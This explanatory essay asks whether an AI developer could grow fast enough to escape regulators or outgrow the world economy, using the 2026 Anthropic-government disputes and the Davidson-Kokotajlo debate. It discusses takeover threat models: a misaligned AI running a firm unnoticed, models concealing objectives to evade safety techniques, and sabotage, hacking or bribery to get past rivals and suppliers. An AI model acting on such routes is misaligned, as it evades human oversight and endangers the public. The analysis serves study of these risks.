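Rijo reports that Anthropic says in its stock market filing that it may "imminently" reach what it calls in its safety policy "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

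The lags measured so far give little evidence that leads are already growing. Open models fell only about a month further behind on Epoch AI's index between October 2025 and May 2026, and the longer lags since then come from different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have also stayed close together. If both speed up their research at about the same time, neither gains much on the other.

### Will there be few suppliers or many?

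Economists have long known that an industry tends to have few suppliers when fixed costs are high and each extra copy of the product costs little to make. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton added that market growth doesn't necessarily bring in more suppliers. If customers strongly prefer the best product, companies in a larger market spend more on research to win those customers, and newcomers have to match that spending.

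Cournot's formula gives a rough idea of the numbers. With a price elasticity of one, each of n companies sells R ÷ n, where R is the whole market's revenue, and keeps 1 ÷ n of its sales after production costs. Its gross profit is therefore R ÷ n². If each company must also spend F on research to stay in the race, the market can support

n = √(R ÷ F)

companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined run-rate revenue of about $131 billion in October 2026, and OpenAI's research spending in early 2026 came to about $34 billion a year, which gives two companies. If revenue grew tenfold and research costs stayed the same, there would be room for six. If research costs also grew tenfold, there would still be room for only two.

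Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra apply similar reasoning to AI in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They describe fierce competition among developers but expect economies of scale to push the market toward fewer suppliers. They also worry that one company could gain a large enough lead to dominate the market, and that companies controlling chips or cloud services could use that control to force out AI rivals.

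For now there are more competitors than the formula allows, because they don't all have to cover their research costs from AI sales. OpenAI's investors accept its losses. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, and Google also designs its own chips. Moonshot and DeepSeek give their model weights away. If investors lost patience, some of these companies would leave the market, and the rest could charge more. But the published weights would stay available, which would limit price increases for work that the open models can do.

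### Who gains when AI labor is cheap for everyone?

If competition pushes the price of a job from $100 to $1, the customer gains $99 and the AI developers gain almost nothing. Business customers may not keep the savings for long. Sacra cites a report that the accounting and consulting firm PwC used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. The first insurer to do this can undercut its rivals or earn more on each policy. Once every insurer has done it, premiums fall and the gain goes to the people who buy insurance. Office workers who compete with the AI may still lose more in wages than they gain from lower prices.

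Owners of scarce complements to AI, such as chip plants, power stations and mines, would also gain. Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on serving customers in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A supplier with no real competitor, such as the chip-machine maker ASML, might demand even more, though writers on AI takeover disagree about how strong its position would be.

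An automated firm could share in these gains by buying such assets while its lead still gives it high profits. If it waits until its rivals have similar AI, it will have to bid against them for the same power stations and mines, and the owners will know how much they can charge.

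## How soon would outsiders notice, and how fast could they act?

A firm that buys power stations and mines has to deal with sellers, bankers and regulators, who can all see that it is getting rich. Selling AI labor also attracts notice, and outsiders could tell that Anthropic was growing very fast without seeing its accounts. According to Axios, more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude by April 2026, and that number had doubled in less than two months.

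### What outsiders can see

Suppliers often know about a customer's growth before it happens, because they have to build for it. A chip company learns of a customer's plans years ahead, when the customer reserves capacity. Accounting rules require a listed supplier to report when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though it can usually leave out the customer's name.

Outsiders can see buildings and power plants. A large data center needs a connection from the local utility, and one with its own gas turbines usually needs an air pollution permit, which is open to public comment. In 2025, after xAI had applied for a permit for 15 turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee, an environmental law group flew over with a thermal camera and found 33 that appeared to be running.

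The tax authority sees a company's profit only after a delay, and the law forbids it to publish the figures. Auditors see more because they compare the accounts with bank statements and invoices. Most large lenders require an audit.

A fully automated firm would hire few people as it grew, so outsiders would lack one familiar sign of growth. It would post few job advertisements, pay few wages, and have hardly any employees who might talk to a reporter or a regulator.

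American law adds formal notices. These are the main ones for companies and their investors in 2026:

| Event | Who finds out | When |
|---|---|---|
| A merger or large share purchase, generally above $133.9 million | Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department | Before the deal closes, usually followed by a 30-day wait |
| An investor passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares | The public | Within five business days, or later if the investor is passive |
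| A private company has over $10 million in assets and 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not accredited investors | The public | Within 120 days of the end of its financial year |
| A company offers shares to the public | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then the public | At least 15 days before the company starts presenting the offering to investors |
| A listed company completes a major acquisition | The public | Within four business days |
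| A large listed company ends its financial year | The public | Within 60 days |

These rules are meant to let regulators and other investors learn of a change while they can still respond to it. They generally treat companies under common control, or investors who act together, as one. The government can also challenge a merger of any size, whether or not the companies had to report it.

Officials sometimes see a company's disclosures much earlier than the public does. Anthropic had sent the SEC its paperwork for a share offering by July 1, when *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the filing. The public first saw the prospectus on October 26.

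The faster a firm grows, the sooner all of this information goes out of date. A large listed company publishes its annual accounts 60 days after the end of the year. In that time, a firm that doubles every year grows by 12%, and one that doubles every four months grows by 41%.

Outsiders can also see a firm's growth much more easily than they can see who controls it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it could lose sight of its own operations as it relies more on Claude for work such as software engineering. The company also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. If misaligned AI managed a firm, outsiders might read accurate financial accounts for years without learning that the money served the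 AI's goals.

### What drew a reaction in 2026

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the best test so far of how people react to a fast-growing AI developer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon announces that it is a supply-chain risk | Contract terms and politics |
| March 26 | A California judge sides with Anthropic in an early ruling | Anthropic's lawsuit |
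| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington refuses to block the designation for now | Anthropic's lawsuit |
| April 13 | Axios compares Anthropic's growth with Standard Oil's | Size |
| June | David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, makes a comparison with Rockefeller | Size, and perhaps politics |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department's export controls lead Anthropic to withdraw two models | Capability |
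| July 1 | Anthropic restores access, a day after the controls end | Negotiations |
| August 27 | The California judge rules that the government acted illegally | Anthropic's lawsuit |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds a parallel designation | Anthropic's lawsuit |

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin recounts what followed in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. At 3:47 p.m. that day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, a label Congress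 had created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries.

Some agencies acted the same day. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. Hegseth also told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Lin found that he had no legal power to do that.

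The export controls were a response to what Anthropic's models could do. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to turn both models off for everyone to comply. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak," a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use in cyberattacks. It replied that the technique had found only minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

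In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release. DW reports that the company also promised to look for security risks. Fable 5 returned 19 days after it disappeared.

OpenAI received similar treatment. It limited the June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, which suggests that officials really were worried about what the new models could do. The think tank does not rule that out, but it argues that the government's record of punishing opponents gives little reason to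 trust its motives.

Anthropic's size mostly drew commentary. The Axios columnist searched for any company that had grown as fast from a similar base and found none. John D. Rockefeller took 34 years to give Standard Oil near-monopoly control of its industry. Sacks had previously accused Anthropic of using fears about AI to get favorable regulation, so politics may have influenced his comparison.

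Neither the Pentagon nor the Commerce Department gave Anthropic's size as a reason for its actions, but size may have mattered indirectly. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and a way around the safeguards is more worrying in a product that so many people can use.

The company kept growing despite the interventions. Its older models stayed available during the export controls, and its run-rate revenue rose by more than a third between mid-May and the end of July.

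### How long an order takes, and how long a lawsuit takes

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and the company announced the same day that it was withdrawing the models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes it as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

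Four days earlier, Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block any permit requirement for AI developers that lacked a plausible legal basis. The Commerce Department used its existing export control powers, and negotiations ended the dispute in less than three weeks. Axios' *AI+ Government* described federal policy that month as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Under such a policy, the government can act very quickly, but nobody can be sure what will prompt it to act.

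Antitrust law works much more slowly. The Justice Department sued to break up Standard Oil in November 1906, and the Supreme Court upheld the breakup in May 1911. In October 2020 the department sued Google over its dominance of online search, and a judge decided on remedies in September 2025. By then AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, and the judge took this into account when he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google then appealed.

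During a delay of length T, a firm with a doubling time of D grows by a factor of

2^(T ÷ D)

The table applies this to a firm that doubles every year.

| Action | Time | Doublings | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hours | 0 | Almost none |
| First review of a merger | 30 days | 0.1 | 6% |
| Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products | 180 days | 0.5 | 41% |
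| Standard Oil, from lawsuit to Supreme Court ruling | 4.5 years | 4.5 | 23-fold |
| Google search, from lawsuit to remedies | 4.9 years | 4.9 | 29-fold |

If Anthropic kept doubling its revenue every 9.5 months, its pace in autumn 2026, its run rate would grow about 71-fold during a case as long as Google's, from $81 billion to nearly $6 trillion. A remedy designed for the company at the start of the case would be of little use by the end.

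The government might not have an antitrust case. American law allows a company to be very large, and even to have a monopoly if it got there by offering a better product. The government has to prove that the company gained or kept its power by unfairly excluding rivals. Rockefeller did this by pressuring railroads into secret rebate deals and buying competitors that had no choice but to sell, while Axios attributes Anthropic's growth to customer demand.

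A firm that grew by acquiring other companies would face quicker action, because it can't complete a large merger until a waiting period ends. Antitrust agencies can extend that period by asking for more documents, and they can sue to block the deal.

A company can usually operate much as before during an antitrust case, so a fast-growing firm gains from every year of delay. An export control, by contrast, usually applies while the company argues against it, which gives the company a strong reason to settle. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares in June, which gave it another reason to settle. Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could turn off Anthropic's models at any time.

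### Could the firm become too useful to restrain?

Suppose one company's AI runs hospital billing, maintains half the country's software and helps operate its air defenses. Switching it off would do immediate harm, and officials might be unsure how dangerous it was to leave it on. They could easily put off the decision until the firm was too powerful to restrain.

The firm could also pay for political influence. All reported US federal lobbying cost about $4.4 billion in 2024, or 5% to 6% of Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. The firm could use cheap AI lawyers to challenge every order it received.

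The Pentagon's behavior gives this argument some support. Trump told most agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months. At the February meeting, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were very close to agreeing on a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had begun to use it, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling.

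But Anthropic received the designation despite Claude's usefulness, which also gave the government a reason to want more control. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the military needs, if Anthropic did not drop its limits. Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalization as a political risk, according to Nolan.

Customers' dependence on Fable 5 did not prevent the export controls either. Greenberg Traurig warned of possible interruptions for companies that had built the model into their systems, but those companies could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. A firm whose AI was 20 months ahead of everyone else's would be much harder to replace.

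Lawsuits protected Anthropic only partly. The company won its first ruling in California about four weeks after the designation. It also challenged the designation separately in a Washington appeals court, which was far more sympathetic to the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that this court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The court refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly.

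In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. A week later a Pentagon official said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The Washington court then voted two to one to uphold the designation under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Better lawyers might have won more of these rulings, but even if an AI could write a brief in a minute, the company would still have to wait for judges to read it.

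Dependence on a supplier is also a reason to act early, because the more a military relies on a supplier, the more harm that supplier could do. In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

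This fear would be justified if misaligned AI ran the supplier, but Lin found little basis for it in Anthropic's case. Once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

The events of 2026 are strong evidence that officials can act within hours, but weak evidence that they would act against the right company. Officials punished a company for refusing certain contract terms and recalled a model over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. A firm run by misaligned AI might accept every contract term and pass every security test, which would give officials much less reason to intervene.

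The orders also worked because Anthropic obeyed them. If a firm refused, the government could turn to the companies that own its data centers and supply its electricity. Anthropic would be very vulnerable to this because it rents nearly all of its equipment. A firm that owned its power plants and factories would be less vulnerable, but police and soldiers could still reach all of them.

### Why quiet growth is slower

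Most ways to grow fast involve many other people, so a firm that preferred to avoid attention would find it hard to grow fast unnoticed. Public share offerings raise a lot of money at once, but buyers want to see the accounts first. Mergers add factories faster than construction does, but regulators review large mergers.

Doing without outside investors would delay the firm by years. In the earlier example of a firm with falling returns, it roughly doubled the time needed to reach $3.2 trillion. If the firm also did without mergers, it would have to wait for new plants to be built.

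Publicity also helps a company sell. Anthropic announced many of its revenue figures itself, which reassured investors and probably also customers who wanted a supplier with a track record. An unknown firm would have to start with smaller orders.

Renaissance's Medallion fund has made a fortune about as quietly as any business has, but it has stayed fairly small, and people in finance have known about it for decades.

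At a much larger scale, the firm could not hide its growth from its suppliers. If it raised its yearly spending on equipment from $50 billion to $100 billion, other companies' sales to it would have to rise by $50 billion. Spreading the equipment across many sites would not change that total. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so they would notice the increase even if nobody else did.

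Better AI is easier to hide than new factories. A developer that holds back a model gives up revenue but can still extend its lead. The government's fastest reaction in 2026 was to a new AI capability, but the public could already use the model that had it.

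## Could one firm outgrow the rest of the world?

A developer that kept its best AI to itself could use it to design and run factories that build more factories. If these multiplied fast enough, the developer might own more productive machinery than everyone else combined before any rival had equally good AI. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The essay is mostly about countries, but an appendix applies the argument to a single company. He calls all of it speculative.

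Davidson is interested in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Economic growth might provide one without any attack, but economic size alone may not be enough. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, and Russia's nuclear weapons still keep the United States from dominating it.

### A race to $400 trillion

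In Davidson's scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on the best AI. It automates AI research before anyone else and makes a burst of progress. Then it protects its lead by buying most of the world's compute, which it can afford because its demonstrations impress investors and its software gets more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favorable rules or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. By this point AI does far more thinking than people, so the company controls nearly all the world's cognitive labor.

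It still needs machines for that labor to direct. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. The company can't buy its way past that, even at $1 trillion a year, so its machines have to build more machines. He generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before another developer catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with

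$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has.

The starting sum is already more than four times what Anthropic had raised from investors by November 2026. The company would have to spend it on equipment that can make more equipment, which a data center can't do by itself. The world now invests about $2.5 trillion a month. To double on schedule, the company would have to add equipment worth 40% of that amount in the first month, 80% in the second and more than all of it in the third, so it would need to make nearly everything itself almost from the start. In the ninth month it would add $256 trillion worth of equipment, over eight times what the world now invests in a year.

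Davidson thinks machines probably wouldn't multiply this fast right after AI reaches human level. He estimates a doubling time of about one year at that point, so $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't, because it would need a strong monopoly, extremely fast self-copying machines and a government that did not intervene.

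### How sensitive is the result?

The time the company needs depends on four numbers:

time = log₂(W ÷ K) ÷ (1 ÷ D − 1 ÷ E)

Here W is the rest of the world's capital, K is the company's starting capital, D is the company's doubling time, and E is the rest of the world's doubling time. The logarithm gives the number of doublings the company needs to catch up, which is 8.6 if it starts with $1 trillion. If the rest of the world doesn't grow, 1 ÷ E is zero.

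| Starting capital | Rest of the world | Company doubles every month | Every three months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | No growth | 10.6 months | 2.7 years | 10.6 years |
| $1 trillion | No growth | 8.6 months | 2.2 years | 8.6 years |
| $10 trillion | No growth | 5.3 months | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |
| $1 trillion | Doubles every four years | 8.8 months | 2.3 years | 11.5 years |
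| $1 trillion | Doubles every year | 9.4 months | 2.9 years | Never |

The company's doubling time matters far more than its starting capital, since starting with ten times as much saves only 3.3 doublings. Similarly, the $400 trillion estimate of the world's capital doesn't need to be exact, because a figure twice as large would add only one doubling. The target may be lower, because houses and shops make up much of the world's capital and do little for fast growth. If only a quarter of the total counted, the company would need two fewer doublings.

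Growth elsewhere makes little difference to a company that doubles every month, but it can keep a slower one from ever catching up with the rest of the world. This happens if everyone else gets the same AI and their machines double as fast as the company's.

The best closed models have a four-month lead over open ones. With monthly doublings, a lead of that length would take the company from $1 trillion to only $16 trillion, or 4% of what it needs.

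### Why the deadline moved

Davidson argues that the company would have to outgrow the rest of the world before rivals get similar AI, because manufacturers usually get better at making things with practice. Suppose rivals catch up when the company has $100 trillion of capital and the rest of the world has $400 trillion. The next time the rest of the world doubled its capital, it would build about four times as much as the company had ever built. It would therefore learn more than the company, and its stock of machines would soon double faster.

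This assumes that experience matters a lot and that intelligence matters very little. A company with smarter AI might learn more from each robot it builds. It would also use lessons from each generation of machines to improve the next, whereas the rest of the world would build the same quantity all at once.

In a correction added after a reader questioned the timing, Davidson says he now thinks the relevant doubling time is the one just after the software intelligence explosion, not the one just after AI reaches human level. By then the company's AI would be much more capable, and there would have been more time to experiment with robots. The company needs to be ahead by the time its rivals have been through the same burst of progress, because their AI would then be nearly as good.

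The correction makes the scenario more plausible, but Davidson also came to think $1 trillion and a nine-month lead were too generous. He suggested the most plausible versions have a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and a robot population that doubles every month at first and then faster.

The company needs accelerating growth to pass $400 trillion within six months. At a steady one doubling a month, $250 billion grows to only $16 trillion in that time. If the growth rate instead doubles after every three doublings, as in *The Industrial Explosion*, the first three doublings take three months, the next three take six weeks, and the three after that take about three weeks. The company then passes $400 trillion in less than another week, about five and a half months after it started. By then its machines are doubling in under four days, which is faster than anyone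 knows how to build anything large. Davidson still thinks this probably won't happen.

### Superexponential growth

Economists call growth that keeps speeding up superexponential. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes, so an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. Under superexponential growth, the larger one pulls away. The Forethought essay illustrates this with the equation

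Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two economies don't trade, start with outputs of 2 and 1, and each grow at a yearly rate of k times their output, where k is 0.03. Their initial growth rates are then 6% and 3%. The larger economy is 3.5 times the size of the smaller after 10 years and 11 times the size after 15. The formula makes the larger economy's output infinite after 16.7 years, so something would have to slow its growth before then.

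The idea has some support from history. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that world growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, although income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150 years. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when richer families started having fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy could spend its output on making more AI workers and robots.

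The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that these forecasts are highly sensitive to one parameter. If AI and robots do all the work, output depends only on capital raised to some power, α. If α is above one, growth accelerates without limit, but if it is even slightly below one, diminishing returns eventually slow growth. This is a good objection to forecasts about the very long run, but a weaker one for a company that needs only a 400-fold increase. With α at 0.95, the company's growth rate would fall by about a quarter over that increase, while with α at 0.8 it would fall by 70%, and the company would probably fail to outgrow the rest of the world.

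### Trade and copying

Economies trade, so the relevant size is that of a whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow without trading with other countries, the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest this way, and he thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the American economy made a similar gain, growing eightfold relative to all others, it would produce 72% of the total.

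In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why having twice a rival's output could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. At recent growth rates, a country takes about 30 years to double its output.

A company with $1 trillion of physical capital has 0.25% of the world's total. By the equation above, if it had the same technology as the rest of the world, it would grow at 1/400 of the rest of the world's rate. Under superexponential growth, a small company therefore falls behind unless its technology is much better than everyone else's. A big country could outgrow the rest of the world partly because of its size, but the company would have to rely almost entirely on its lead in AI.

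A firm would struggle to keep such a lead because others can copy its technology. In the 20th century, Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. Rivals can buy the leader's robots and take them apart, or train their own AI on the answers its AI gives. Davidson gives the example of o1, an early OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing o1 with a graph of how its results improved with more thinking.

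A government would find it hard to prevent copying, since its own companies would compete to sell their inventions abroad. A single company can refuse sales that help its competitors, so Davidson expects copying to be less of a problem for it. But others own most of the world's factories and employ most of its workers. If the company's AI directed workers in a German robot factory and nobody else sold such AI, the company might take most of the profit. The robots would still be in Germany, where the government could tax what they produce.

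### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks a company might be able to outgrow the rest of the world by trading with it, as he explains in the comments on a forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. The company would sell drugs, films, games, software and advice, and spend the income on raw materials and physical labor. It would use these to develop new industrial technology and then a self-sustaining robot economy. Once that economy was large enough, the company would no longer need customers, and cash would be nearly worthless to it.

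The company would keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell only the second best. Customers would still buy, because everyone else's products would be much worse. Davidson objected that people with money could buy advanced technology and compete. Kokotajlo answered that the company wouldn't sell them anything that would let them compete.

The two were thinking partly of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first learned to collect the rest could make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson thinks a leader might do this but is unsure whether it could take more than its share.

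Kokotajlo's plan requires $250 billion in six months. To earn that much, even with no costs, the company would need sales at a rate of $500 billion a year, about six times Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. New drugs would also need trials before the company could sell them, and a sudden rush to buy raw materials would raise their prices. Investors could supply much of the money instead, but the company would have to show them some evidence that the plan could work.

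The two men also disagreed about how fast others could copy the company's inventions. Kokotajlo argued that if AI made progress 100 times as fast, human engineers would still take months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, since a copier also has AI and starts with more clues than the inventor had. They were picturing different situations. Kokotajlo had in mind a world where one side has superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and the other has only human engineers. Davidson imagined an American leader and a Chinese developer six months behind, with European companies using AI from both.

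Davidson then guessed that six months of a very fast software intelligence explosion might equal having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He conceded that German companies with the weaker AI might well copy too slowly. But they would have roughly equal AI after the software intelligence explosion ended, and they could still catch up if building up industry took many more years. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would already have a huge industrial base when the software explosion ended.

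Kokotajlo (2019) made an earlier version of this argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, and later found a mistake in it. He imagined a world that changes 10 to 100 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution, and gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would gain the ability to take over. In his model, the leading project uses every public idea plus its own secret ones, so it can stay ahead even though everyone else together produces more ideas. He expected leaks to stay about as slow as they are now, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

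In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. A project with 100 secret ideas is two years ahead of rivals who produce 50 a year. If everyone starts inventing ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of only about ten weeks. The mistake matters less in the scenario he discussed with Davidson, because the leader's own AI speeds up its research first, and the rivals speed up only when they have similar AI.

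### Could ASML demand most of the gains?

Davidson's other main objection was that the company would need help from existing manufacturers, which might charge a great deal for it. His example was the monopolist ASML, whose chip-printing machines cost $400 million each, according to Gizmodo's *How the Biggest Monopoly in AI Is Keeping Its Throne*. The company's AI could combine its ideas with ASML's knowledge to make a much better machine, but it isn't obvious who would get the profit. If the offer is poor, ASML can wait six months and work with the next developer.

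In a simple bargaining model, what each side gets depends heavily on what it could have without a deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new machine is worth 100 to the two sides together. Each side gets what it could have without a deal, plus half of whatever is left.

| Situation | ASML without a deal | Company without a deal | ASML gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival will have similar AI in six months | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
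| The company can keep rivals away | 0 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| It can also build most of the machine itself | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

If suppliers took half of the gains and this halved the company's growth rate, the company would need about 17 months instead of nine to grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion.

Kokotajlo thought the company could get around ASML by hacking it to steal its designs, buying it in a hostile takeover, or persuading or bribing its staff and directors. He thought it could also offer ASML's suppliers huge sums and build its own machines in under six months. He added that ASML is close to the hardest case, since robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing have many competing suppliers.

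Davidson agreed that ASML was among the hardest cases but doubted that these methods would work. He argued that ASML already expects hackers and keeps important knowledge in its employees' heads and on computers with no internet connection. He also argued that going to the suppliers would take many months, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of the suppliers' output. A report by TechPowerUp supports him. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that Carl Zeiss, which makes the lenses, would need a new factory, new equipment and more staff to increase production, and that each lens then takes more than 12 months to make. Better AI might shorten that, but probably not to a few weeks on the first attempt.

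ASML's recent behavior suggests it might not drive such a hard bargain. MBI Deep Dives' *ASML 1Q'26 Update* (2026) reports that its managers declined to use the chip shortage to squeeze customers. ASML also needs those customers, and Asia Times' *ASML as the last polite monopolist* (2026) argues that only TSMC can buy enough of the newest machines to pay for ASML's research. But ASML expects to sell to the same chipmakers for decades, which gives it a good reason to treat them well. It would have much less reason to hold back with a customer that might soon make it obsolete.

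Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, for instance through sabotage. ASML would then have nothing to gain by waiting. He also accepted that an extraordinarily persuasive AI might talk suppliers into giving up most of the gains.

Davidson ended by listing the main points he thought the answer depends on, and Kokotajlo's arguments depend on the same ones: how much AI improves during the software intelligence explosion, how fast machines can double as it ends, how long one company keeps its monopoly on superintelligence, and whether it can take nearly all the gains from trading with companies like ASML. They disagree most about how fast machines can double. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether doubling times would fall below three months soon after the software intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo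 expects very fast growth even if governments hold AI back. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year under the slowdown his team proposed in 2026.
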